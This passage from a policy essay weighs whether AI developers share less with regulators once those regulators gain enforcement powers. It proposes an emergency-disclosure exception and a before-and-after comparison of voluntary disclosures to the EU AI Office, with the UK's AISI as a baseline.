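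The two bodies also need a rule for emergencies. If the center got 45% on a model that the developer was about to release with weak safeguards, few people would want it to stay silent. The aviation scheme has exceptions for accidents and crimes, and an AI scheme could have one for imminent danger to life. If this exception raised a developer's estimate of misuse from 5% to 7%, sharing would still be worth 0.6. The institute could keep the engineer's nine days confidential, because the verifier could get the logs itself.

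Separating the verifier from the institute requires two sets of scarce specialists. It also means the institute will sometimes know about a broken promise and be unable to tell the verifier. That seems a reasonable trade for keeping the engineers' help when the lapse puts nobody in immediate danger.

### How to find out

The EU is the best place to test the objection. The AI Office was already holding dialogues with developers before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It could therefore compare how much they gave it beyond the code's requirements before and after that date, including early models, extra test results and unprompted warnings. It would also have to judge how useful the material was, because a developer could send more of it but include less useful information.

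Developers might volunteer less to the Office because of its new powers, or because the summer's incidents made them more guarded everywhere. AISI's powers did not change, so it could provide a comparison. Suppose the average developer volunteered ten useful items a quarter to each body before August. If the Office then received six and AISI nine, the powers would account for about three of the four items the Office lost. That could be an underestimate, because developers knew in advance when the powers would begin and some may have become cautious before then.

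The Office should also record how often its formal requests reveal something important that the dialogues had missed. The results would favour a mandate if developers volunteered only a little less and the requests regularly exposed lapses like the engineer's. If voluntary help collapsed and the requests revealed almost nothing new, Britain and the United States would have a good reason to keep their institutes' access voluntary. Outsiders can't count these cases, but the Office could publish the totals without naming any company.
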